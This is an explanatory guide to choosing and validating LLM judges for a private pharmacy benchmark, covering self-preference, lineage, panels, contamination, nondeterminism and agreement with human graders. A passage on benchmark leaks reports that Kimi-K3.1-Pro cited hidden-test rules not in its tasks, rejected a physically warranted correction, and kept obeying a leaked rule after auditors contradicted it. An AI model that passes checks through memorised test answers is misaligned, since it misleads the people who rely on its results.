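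Li and colleagues took 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer all of them. They trained one copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They used the base versions of both models because the chat versions might already have learned from another model's outputs.

The three teachers then judged the students' answers in pairs on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general instructions.

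To measure the bias, let WR(i, j) be the share of comparisons that student i wins when student j's teacher is the judge. The preference leakage score compares each student's win rate under its own teacher with its average under both teachers:

AVG(i, j) = (WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)) / 2

score = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)]

Suppose judge 1 prefers its own student 60 to 40, and judge 2 prefers its own 55 to 45. Student 1 wins 60% under judge 1 and 45% under judge 2, which averages 52.5%. Its win rate under its own teacher, judge 1, is 7.5 points, or 14.3%, above that average. Student 2 wins 55% under judge 2 and 40% under judge 1, which averages 47.5%, so its win rate under its own teacher is 15.8% above its average. The score is the mean of 14.3% and 15.8%, or about 15%.

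When the students are about equally good, the score is roughly the number of points a student loses when the other teacher judges instead. Here that is 60 − 45 = 15.

| Teachers, also the judges | Student | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | Mistral 7B | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 | Mistral 7B | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
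| Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 14B | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | Mistral 7B | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |

The bias was large in every pair that included Gemini and close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama. But the score depends only on how far the two judges disagree, so it would be zero even for two biased judges if they favoured the same style, and it doesn't show which judge in a pair is biased. Li and colleagues therefore had three people compare the students' answers to 100 of the questions. Measured against their votes, Gemini favoured its own students the most and Llama the least.

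### What strengthens or weakens the bias

Most of the follow-up tests used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, whose score was 23.6%. The score fell to 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged them, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. An extra generation of training lowered the score much less. When Li and colleagues trained new students on answers written by the first students, the score was still 19.3%, or 22.3% if those answers were to different prompts.

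Diluting the teacher's answers with human-written text or other models' answers reduced the bias roughly in proportion, with no threshold below which it vanished. Within the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, the smallest students had the highest bias scores. Schaeffer and colleagues found the reverse for leaked test items, from which larger models gained more. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns surface features, such as formatting.

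The score also depended on the type of training. It was 5.2% when the teachers picked the better of two answers instead of writing them. There was no bias in the teacher's favour (−2.7%) when the students saw four of a teacher's answers in their prompt.

The judges could not recognise their own students' answers much better than chance, so asking a judge whether an answer looks familiar is no safeguard. The students' answers did carry traces of their teachers, since a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time.

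Editing the answers can remove some of these traces. Rewriting them to neutralise their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. Li and colleagues then tested remedies on human-labelled comparisons involving GPT-4 and its students, measuring how lopsided GPT-4's errors were. Neither warning the judge about bias nor paraphrasing the text helped, and step-by-step reasoning lowered the measure only from 17.8 to 15.6. Contextual calibration, the only remedy that worked well, lowered it to 7.3 by estimating the bias on a separate set of similar comparisons and correcting for it. For most groups, it would be simpler to pick an unrelated judge.

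There is little evidence that this affects real leaderboards. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as its judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters did. The Vicuna models learned from GPT outputs, but three models are too few to rule out other causes.

### Judges that grade their own answers

Self-preference is a more direct bias, in which a judge favours its own answers. The pharmacy group would risk this bias if it used one of its ten tested models as the judge.

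*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on material much like the pharmacy benchmark. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven ranked them on average. The mean gap was 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

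Hiding the authors' names does little to reduce the bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the bias shrank slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the rubric didn't reduce the bias.

Part of the effect could be noise. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would rank its own 4.5th on average, which would look generous if the answer deserved seventh place. Noise could therefore explain the small figure for Qwen 3.8 27B, whose answers the other judges ranked around seventh, but not the figure for Claude Opus 5. The other judges ranked Opus's answers around second, so noise would have moved them down, but Opus ranked them first almost every time. The doctors' review of the answers is unfinished, so it isn't yet clear whose ranking is more accurate.

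In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) designed a control for this kind of noise. They took questions that a judge had answered badly and had it compare its own bad answer with a better one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's bad answer and repeated the comparison. If the judge prefers both bad answers equally often, the cause is the difficulty of the question rather than self-preference. This control accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that would have been reported in four earlier experiments.

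The remaining difference was large for some models. On MMLU, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62%, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 0.3 points.

### Why open weights do not solve the problem

All of these biases depend on how a judge was trained, so open-weight judges can have them too. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) in 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own answers, but each family's judge did judge answers from other models in its family. Each family received more support from its own judge than from the other three, with gaps ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

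These figures compare different judges on the same family's answers. The more obvious method, which compares one judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, mixes bias with answer quality. It estimated a bias of 16 points for Qwen, the strongest family, and almost zero for Yi, the weakest. The corrected method estimated 7.6 points for both.

Text from related models was also easier for the judges to predict, with each token given about twice the probability on average. Adjusting for this difference removed 61% of the estimated family effect. Awuni and colleagues don't treat familiarity as a proven cause, because text can be both predictable and good.

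A model family's reputation is a poor substitute for testing the particular judge, because results for the same family can differ between studies. Llama looks like the safest choice in several of them. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma judges overrated Gemma models on HealthBench, by nearly 11 points in one case, and that Llama judges showed no strong effect. In Roytburg and colleagues' controlled test on MMLU, however, Llama 3.3 70B had the largest self-preference, at 23 points.

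An open-weight judge can also be related to a commercial model. Kim and colleagues trained Prometheus on feedback written by GPT-4, so it is related to both GPT-4 and Llama 2, the model they started with. Using Prometheus locally to grade GPT models would keep the test items private, but the scores might still be biased.

### Evaluators trained on the samples that validate them

A judge can also be contaminated in the ordinary sense if its training included the human ratings that researchers use to validate it, like an annotator that has memorised its test labels.

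Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, found this problem in models that score image captions. Three recent collections of human ratings, Polaris, Nebula and Spica, are used both to train and to test these models. Each has its own training and test sets, but the collections overlap. The Spica training set contains 68.4% of the samples in the Polaris test set, almost always with identical human ratings.

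To see whether the duplicates mattered, the researchers retrained Pearl, a scoring model built on Spica, with and without them. They measured agreement with people by Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings and equals 100 here when they match perfectly. On the Polaris test set, Pearl scored 61.3 with the duplicates and 57.6 without them. The gain was 6.4 points on the duplicated samples but only 1.2 on samples with unseen images. It also grew with each pass through the training data, from 2.5 points to 10.4, which is consistent with memorisation. Pearl came twelfth among the ranked methods without the duplicates, but would almost certainly have come first with them.

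DENEB, a scoring model trained on Nebula, gained less than one point, although its training set contained half of the Polaris test set. Nebula stores each caption once with its average rating, while Pearl's training set, Spica, stores every rating separately, so Pearl was trained on each duplicated caption about six times per pass. Pearl also seems to memorise more readily than DENEB. The amount of overlap alone therefore doesn't show how much a score is inflated.

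The papers that introduced these scoring models used test sets that didn't duplicate the models' training data. Overlap becomes a problem when later papers compare the models across collections. Zhang and colleagues could find the overlap only because the training sets were public, and they had to match images by pixels because the file names differed. They left commercial judges out of their ranking, partly because nobody outside the companies can audit the training data. The open-weight judges they used are only a little better, since their developers don't document individual training images either.

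The pharmacy group can most safely validate a judge against ratings that its own pharmacists have written and never published. A published agreement figure for a specialised judge is weak evidence until somebody has searched the judge's training data for the validation samples.

### How to check a model's lineage

Model cards and technical reports are the best place to start checking whether a judge is related to the tested model, because some developers name the teacher, the model whose outputs they used for training. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) recounts Meta's report that it made the two smallest Llama 3.2 text models by pruning Llama 3.1 and training the pruned models on a larger model's outputs, and Google's report that it used a larger teacher's predictions to help train the small Gemma 2 models. A model can also be related to two families. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, for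 example, has weights from Qwen and learned its reasoning from DeepSeek, so neither a Qwen judge nor a DeepSeek judge is independent of it.

Where the documents are silent, several technical tests can help, but they detect different things.

| Test | What it needs | What it can detect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Weights of both models | Fine-tuned, pruned or compressed versions of the same model | Does not detect a student that shares no weights with its teacher |
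| Comparing output probabilities | 250 runs of each model | General similarity, even without shared weights | Suggests a relationship but does not establish it |
| Comparing a student with its earlier version | Probabilities from both versions, and text from possible teachers | Which teacher's text the student has moved towards | Designed for one teacher in the final stage of training |

*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes how to compare models' weights and warns that a match alone doesn't prove where a model came from. *TokenPrint* (2026) covers comparing output probabilities. The method in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) is the closest to what is needed to check for preference leakage, because it looks for a model's teacher. It correctly identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of several models, but the paper doesn't establish what the method would report if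 one model wrote the training data and another reworded them. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) similarly traces reasoning models to their teachers and claims success only "to some extent".

None of these tests helps much when the tested model is commercial and its provider returns no probabilities. The group then has to assume that the judge and the tested model may be related, and look for bias in the scores.

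### What a panel of judges can and cannot fix

A panel reduces the influence of any one judge. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-4 with three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On one set of questions, the panel's errors varied less across tested models than any single judge's did, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4. Verga and colleagues worked at Cohere, which makes Command R.

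Averaging judges' scores reduces a bias but doesn't remove it. If one of three judges gives a related model 6 extra points, the panel's average is still 2 points too high. Leaving out the related judge removes those 2 points. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, panels in which one judge came from the same model family as one of the two competitors reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

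Newer tests also show that a panel provides much less independent evidence than its size suggests, because judges make the same mistakes. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about this many independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, or 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39). The best single judge matched or beat the full panel.

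Strong judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They rarely erred, but their errors often coincided. Adding five small open-weight judges to six commercial ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the three strong judges, so independence isn't the only criterion for choosing judges.

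A panel of commercial judges also exposes a private benchmark to several companies at once, while extra local judges cost only computing time.

### A procedure for the running example

The pharmacy group has ten tested models and can choose its judges as follows.

1. List the developer, the starting model and any known teacher of every tested model and every possible judge. Mark missing information as unknown, not as unrelated.
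2. Rule out any judge that is itself a tested model, belongs to a tested model's family or has a known teacher or student among the tested models.
3. Choose two or three of the remaining judges from different families and have each of them grade the same answers from all ten models. If the group dropped a judge only for that judge's relatives, some models would face a stricter panel than others.
4. For each tested model, compare how generous the judges are. Suppose judge A gives one model 74% of the available points and the other nine 66% on average, while judge B gives 67% and 64%. Judge A is 7 points more generous to that model but only 2 points more generous to the rest, which leaves 5 points to explain.
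5. Have a pharmacist read some of the answers behind such a gap. Judge A may be favouring a relative, but judge B may also be missing something good in the answers.
6. Publish each judge's scores separately, along with any changes in the ranking when one judge is left out.

Judges that compare answers in pairs should see each pair in both orders. In Awuni and colleagues' study, switching the order changed the judges' choice of winner in 55% of cases, a problem unrelated to model family.

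The group should also count each question, not each vote, as one observation when it tests for significance. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, counting every vote separately produced a significant difference that the correct test did not support.

If the ten tested models cover every major family, no judge will pass step 2. The group can then use a panel with one judge from each family, so that no tested model has more relatives on the panel than another. This doesn't make the panel neutral, because some judges favour their relatives more than others. If the top model's lead disappears when its relative is left out of the panel, the lead is too fragile to report as a win.

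## What running an open-weight evaluator locally fixes, and what it does not

A judge's bias towards related models comes from its weights, so running it locally doesn't remove the bias. Running an open-weight judge locally does fix other problems, including the exposure of test material. If the pharmacy group downloads the model once and then disconnects the machine from the internet, no company receives the reference answers or rubrics through the judge, and the group doesn't have to trust anyone's promise about storage or training. The judge can run on modest equipment. In *Aynaz* (Islam, 2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, graded a program's explanations of words in technical documents on a desktop computer with two consumer graphics cards.

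Running an evaluator locally also helps with three problems that Michaelov and colleagues describe in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* A commercial model can change or disappear (versioning), hidden components around the model may affect its answers (credit assignment), and the provider shares only part of what the model computes (information restriction).

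### Models that changed or disappeared

Changes between versions can be large. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at identifying prime numbers varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can study the difference further.

Benchmarks can also lose the models they depend on. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares every tested model with a fixed reference model, gpt-4-1106-preview. According to a reply in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, OpenAI shut that model off on 26 March 2026. The benchmark still works with the saved reference answers, but nobody can get that model's answers to new questions.

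A model can even disappear in the middle of a study. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges but had to drop the comparison when the older one became unavailable on Google's cloud platform. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gave users of Claude Opus 4.1 two months' notice, announcing on 5 June 2026 that it would retire the model on 5 August. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists "limitations on research" among the downsides of retiring models and commits the company to preserving their weights. That helps outside researchers only if Anthropic lets them use the preserved models.

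Withdrawing a judge doesn't make its earlier scores wrong. If the pharmacists checked the judge against their own grades in the same week as the run, that check still applies to those scores. A year later, the group may want to add an eleventh model to its comparison. With a saved copy of an open-weight judge, it can grade the new model's 2,000 answers on the old scale. If a provider has retired the judge, the group has to choose another and grade all 22,000 answers with it. Stoltz and colleagues consider replicability more pressing than benchmark scores when social scientists choose a model, and they recommend starting with a small, open one.

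### Hidden prompts and missing probabilities

A request to a commercial model may pass through several components that the customer can't see. The provider may add its own instructions (a system prompt), filter the output or let the model search the web, and can change any of these without changing the model's name. If researchers use such a system to label abusive posts and some requests are refused, they can't tell whether the refusals came from the model or a filter.

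Researchers can run an open-weight model on its own and read everything that goes into it. They should still read the template file that comes with the weights, because some templates insert a default system prompt. Running the model locally doesn't undo its training, so the model may still refuse to label some posts.

Information restriction affects judges directly, because many providers return the text without the token probabilities. Suppose a local judge is about to write its score for a pharmacy answer and gives these probabilities: 1% to a score of 0, 6% to 1, 48% to 2 and 45% to 3. The text will show a 2, which hides how close the decision was. The group could use the expected score instead:

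0 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.06 + 2 × 0.48 + 3 × 0.45 = 2.37

It could also send close decisions like this one to a pharmacist. Asking a commercial judge to state its confidence in words is a poor substitute because, as Michaelov and colleagues explain, such statements are not guaranteed to reflect the model's actual probabilities.

The group's prompt makes these probabilities harder to use because it asks for a sentence of explanation before the score. The probabilities then depend on the explanation the judge happened to write, and may look more decisive than they would across several explanations. Asking for the score first avoids this, but the judge then has to grade without working through the answer in writing.

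### When a commercial model is good enough

Michaelov and colleagues consider commercial models sufficient for showing that some system can do a task at all, and for producing solutions that somebody can verify, such as mathematical proofs. By the same reasoning, a commercial annotator is fine for suggesting labels if a person checks every one. Commercial models are also the right choice for studying how deployed products affect people. If the pharmacy group wants to know how well popular chatbots advise pharmacists, it has to test those chatbots.

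For measuring or comparing models, they accept commercial models only "in principle", and only if providers first solve the versioning problem and, for comparisons, the credit assignment problem. They know of no provider that offers fixed versions and commits to keeping them available. They analyze models as objects of study, but a judge is part of the measurement, so changing the judge can alter the results just as changing the tested model can.

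They also warn against preferring a commercial model only because of its reported performance. A group choosing an evaluator can instead test commercial and open-weight models on its own human-graded sample.

### Public test sets in the training data of open models

Open weights don't guarantee clean training data. The best recent evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. It turned off the signals that normally end an answer, let each model write until it reached a length limit, and searched the output for other items from the same benchmark. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

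An item counted as leaked only if the full question, any answer options and the reference answer all matched, ignoring capitalization and spacing. ERNIE reproduced HumanEval problems in their published order, including the misspelling "examble" in one of them, which strongly suggests that it was trained on the test.

Leakage varied widely between tests. ERNIE recited 35% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but none of MATH-500, a set of competition problems. MiMo-V2.5-Base, from Xiaomi, recited 74% of HumanEval but no complete items from GPQA. A figure of zero doesn't prove that the training data were clean, because a model may have seen items that it didn't recite. A positive figure can also overstate leakage. All four models produced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, a test built from pairs of nearly identical sentences, because a model that sees one sentence of a pair can often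 write the other without having seen it.

To measure how much a score depends on leaked items, the experimenters calculated what they call an Anti-Hack score. It marks every recited item as wrong and leaves the total number of items unchanged. If f is the share of items that the model recited:

Anti-Hack score = (1 − f) × accuracy on the items it did not recite

The table shows the effect on three tests for ERNIE and one for MiMo. The last column is the Anti-Hack score divided by the share of items that the model did not recite.

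| Model and test | Items recited | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100% |
| ERNIE, OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97% |
| ERNIE, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86% |
| MiMo, HumanEval | 73.8% | 98.8 | 25.8 | 98% |

Averaged over all 20 benchmarks, DeepSeek lost 1.5 points, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base lost 1.3 and MiMo lost 5.0. By comparison, ERNIE lost 16.6 points and fell from first place to last.

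The new ranking shows how much of ERNIE's average depends on compromised items, but it doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four models. ERNIE did almost as well on the items it hadn't recited, and its Anti-Hack scores are low mainly because the method assumes that it would have failed every recited question. The last column doesn't establish that ERNIE is good either, since the experimenters may have missed other leaked items and only six HumanEval problems were left. Measuring how good the model is would require new questions.

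The same paper looks for leaks in Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. When solving Terminal-Bench tasks normally, without being prompted to list its instructions, the model stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks. The previous model, Kimi-K3, did so on one. In a task about radioactivity in food, Kimi-K3.1-Pro noted a physical reason for making an extra correction but rejected the correction, citing an instruction that the task didn't contain. The hidden test accepted the result. An earlier audit by R40 Research, which the paper replicates, found that the model kept following a hidden rule even after the auditors edited the task to contradict the rule.

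### When contamination matters in a judge

Contamination of this kind usually does less harm in a judge than in a tested model, which gets undeserved credit for a memorised reference answer. The prompt normally supplies that answer to the judge anyway, and a judge that has memorised it can use it when grading every tested model. The risk is even lower for the pharmacy group, because its items are unpublished and a downloaded judge can't have learned them from a public copy.

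It does matter when a group uses public scores to choose its judge. A group going by the original averages would have picked ERNIE over the other three models, partly because of its scores on tests it could recite. The group would then rely on ERNIE to grade answers to questions ERNIE had never seen. The same applies to an annotator that has memorised the labels of a public dataset, or a judge trained on the ratings that researchers use to validate it.

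Benchmark owners sometimes find mistakes in their answer keys, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. A judge that learned the old key in training might keep grading by it even when the prompt contains the corrected answer. The audit of Kimi-K3.1-Pro makes this plausible, though it tested an agent and not a judge. A group that uses a public benchmark can check for this by putting a false reference answer and a candidate answer that matches it into each of 50 prompts. A judge that follows its instructions should give the candidate answers full credit.

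### Why identical weights can give different verdicts

A saved copy of the weights doesn't guarantee identical scores. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable token, but rounding can change which token that is. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, where the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives 1, because each sum rounds down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding that to 1 rounds up to 1.0078.

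The order of additions depends on the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) and on the batch size, the number of requests processed together. Once two runs pick different tokens, all the text that follows can differ. Yuan and colleagues ran four open-weight models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9 points across the combinations. AIME has only 30 questions, so 9 points is about three questions. On a larger mathematics test, the standard deviation was 1 point. Doing the calculations in FP32, a 32-bit format, removed nearly all the variation.

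Providers' customers can't control any of this. In a paper that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argues that a model's answers vary mainly because the load on the server changes, which changes the batch size. Someone running a judge locally can keep the hardware and batch size constant. The table compares how often verdicts or results changed when researchers repeated the same requests. All the commercial judges ran at temperature zero.

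| Model and task | What changed between runs | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Local Qwen3-30B-A3B judge | Nothing | 0% |
| Local Qwen3-30B-A3B judge | Servers moved from two GPUs to one | 18% |
| Gemini and Claude judges on Google Cloud | Nothing under the user's control | 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judges | Nothing under the user's control | 2.8% and 7.9% |
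| Open-weight models, short labels | Server and load | 0% to 1.5% |
| Open-weight models, long mathematics answers | Server and load | 9.3% to 9.8% |

The first two rows come from Islam, the third from Ayyagari, the fourth from *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) and the last two from *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026). The studies count changes differently. Islam counts a change in any part of the verdict, which gives 18% (24 of 131 verdicts), but no overall score moved by more than 1 point out of 5. The low figures for short labels are good news for annotation, where the output is often a single word.

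Running a model locally doesn't always make its outputs exactly repeatable. In *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of medical AI agents, a measure of random variation fell to zero at temperature zero for three of four local models but stayed at 0.027 for the fourth. That was about the same as the 0.023 for an open-weight model that Groq hosted.

Most of this noise averages out. Suppose 5% of the pharmacy judge's grades change by one point when the group runs it again. That is 100 of the 2,000 grades for each tested model. If every change is equally likely to go up or down, the net change is typically about 10 points (the square root of 100) out of a maximum of 6,000, so the model's score moves by less than 0.2 percentage points. Ayyagari found something similar with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which changed 4.9% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard but kept the same models in the top places in all ten runs.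 Two noisier judges, both versions of Claude Sonnet, changed their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs.

Repeatability mostly helps with checking individual grades and tracing mistakes. It is a weaker argument for local judges than the fact that nobody can withdraw them. But a change of hardware could push many grades in the same direction, so all ten tested models should go through the same judge on the same setup.

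### Renting an open-weight model

Many groups can't run the strongest open-weight models themselves. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro has 3 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 1.5 terabytes, so holding them would require at least 19 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. These groups can rent access from a host instead, but the host then receives every test item under its own terms.

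Renting also brings back part of the versioning problem. Michaelov and colleagues write that hosted open-weight models resolve it, but this is true only if the customer knows exactly what the host is running. Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, chose four open-weight models so that others could replicate the study, but used all four through hosts. One of them, Qwen3-235B-A22B, ran as an FP8 copy, which stores each weight in 8 bits and can behave differently from the original. Some requests for that model and for Llama 4 Maverick went to a different endpoint from the rest. Hung reached Mistral Large 3 under the name "mistral-large-latest", which can point to a different model after the next release.

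Hung documents all this, so readers can at least see what would be hard to repeat. The differences in precision may matter. When Islam compressed a 4-billion-parameter model from about 5 bits per weight to a smaller format, the model correctly explained six fewer of 135 pairs of ambiguous terms. A group that rents a judge model should ask the host which exact release and precision it runs, and whether the host adds a system prompt or filter.

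### What only fully open models allow

The experimenters had to infer from ERNIE's output that it had been trained on HumanEval. With a fully open model, such as Hugging Face's SmolLM, they could have searched the training data. Such a search can also show whether the data include the ratings researchers want to use for validation, or text written by one of the tested models.

This matters most for groups that work with public test sets or public labels. It matters much less to the pharmacy group, whose items are unpublished, so that group can reasonably choose an ordinary open-weight judge if that judge grades more accurately than the fully open ones.

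### Setting up a local judge

Open weights allow others to repeat a study only if its authors record what they ran. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes et al., 2025) examined 640 papers and found that 32% didn't properly identify versions of their models, data or software, and 21% lacked information about the software environment or hardware. Only 13% had no flaws. Half of the 2025 papers with a badge for sharing research materials, which conferences award after a review, still had versioning flaws.

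The pharmacy group can avoid these gaps as follows.

1. Download a specific release of the model, never one labelled "latest". Note the source and date, and check whether the licence allows the group to share its copy.
2. Calculate a SHA-256 hash of each weight file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Check it again before every run.
3. Store a second copy of the weights, the template and the software that runs the model, for example in the university's archive.
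4. Block network access. The container program Docker does this with the option `--network none`, in which case the grading script has to run inside the same container. Programs that run models locally may still go online, as Islam's does once a day to check for a new version. Logs and results should also stay out of folders that synchronise with a cloud service.
5. Record the settings, including the hardware and batch size.
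6. Grade a few hundred answers twice, restarting the software in between, and count the grades that change. If there are many, process one request at a time or switch to FP32. Both are slower.
7. Grade all ten models on this setup and save the complete outputs.

The record from step 5 can be short. This one is invented:

```
Model        Qwen3-30B-A3B, downloaded 1 December 2026
Weights      one file, SHA-256 starts 8b1e40c7
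Precision    4-bit (Q4_K_M)
Software     llama.cpp build b11836, CUDA version
Hardware     one GPU with 24 GB of memory
Settings     temperature 0, seed 42, at most 300 output tokens
Batch size   1
Prompt       judge-prompt-v3.txt, SHA-256 starts 51d90a2f
Repeat test  0 of 300 grades changed
```

The group can publish this record along with the scores without revealing any test items. The hash of the prompt file lets the group keep the rubric private for now and prove later which one it used.

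## Comparing accuracy and cost, and validating the evaluator

A judge can give the same verdicts on every run and still be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges with human labels and tested 16 of them for repeatability. The open-weight model Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, but when comparing two answers, it chose the one in a particular position 69% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders. The pharmacy group therefore also needs to know how well each possible judge agrees with people.

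### Open-weight and commercial judges

Two graders who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The table gives kappa between human labels and some of the judges in Norman and colleagues' study. MT-Bench records which of two answers experts preferred, JudgeBench contains pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench contains pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

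| Judge | Type | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Commercial | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Commercial | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| GPT-5.4 | Commercial | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | 0.461 | 0.720 | 0.873 |
| GPT-oss 120B | Open-weight | 0.441 | 0.687 | 0.880 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open-weight | 0.486 | 0.545 | 0.826 |
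| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |

The best commercial judge leads the best open-weight one by only about 0.02 on MT-Bench and RewardBench, but by 0.155 on JudgeBench. Claude and Gemini are therefore clearly better than open-weight models at deciding which of two answers is correct, but GPT-5.4 did worse on JudgeBench than the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and GPT-oss 120B.

The pharmacy items also have right and wrong answers, so JudgeBench is the most relevant column. The gap may be smaller for the group, because its judge can compare each answer with a reference. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt template and switched off the written reasoning of several models, including Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their results don't show how the judges would compare with reasoning on. Their newest models date from early 2026, and commercial and open-weight developers have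 both released stronger ones since.

The MT-Bench figures are low even though the same judges agreed with people on about 85% of those comparisons. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, can't explain the whole difference. If the three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie) were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. The 85% leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, while kappa presumably includes them, so much of the gap probably comes from judges picking a winner where people saw a tie.

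A judge's rank on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) compared six judges' verdicts with experts' labels on translations into formal logic. Llama 3.3 70B did best, with a kappa of 0.59, compared with 0.46 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.44 for GPT-4.1.

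### Open-weight models trained to judge

Some open-weight models, including the early example Prometheus, are trained specifically for judging. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) notes that Prometheus's developers reported performance comparable to GPT-4 when they supplied a rubric and a reference answer. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this is not evidence that Prometheus could compete with today's commercial judges.

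Newer results show that training a model for a specific task can make up for its small size. *OSReward* (2026) compared judges of computer-use agents, which operate programs by clicking and typing. The best open-weight judges scored just below the best commercial ones, and the gap between the two groups' averages came mainly from the smaller open models. However, OS-Shepherd-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained for this task, matched the commercial average.

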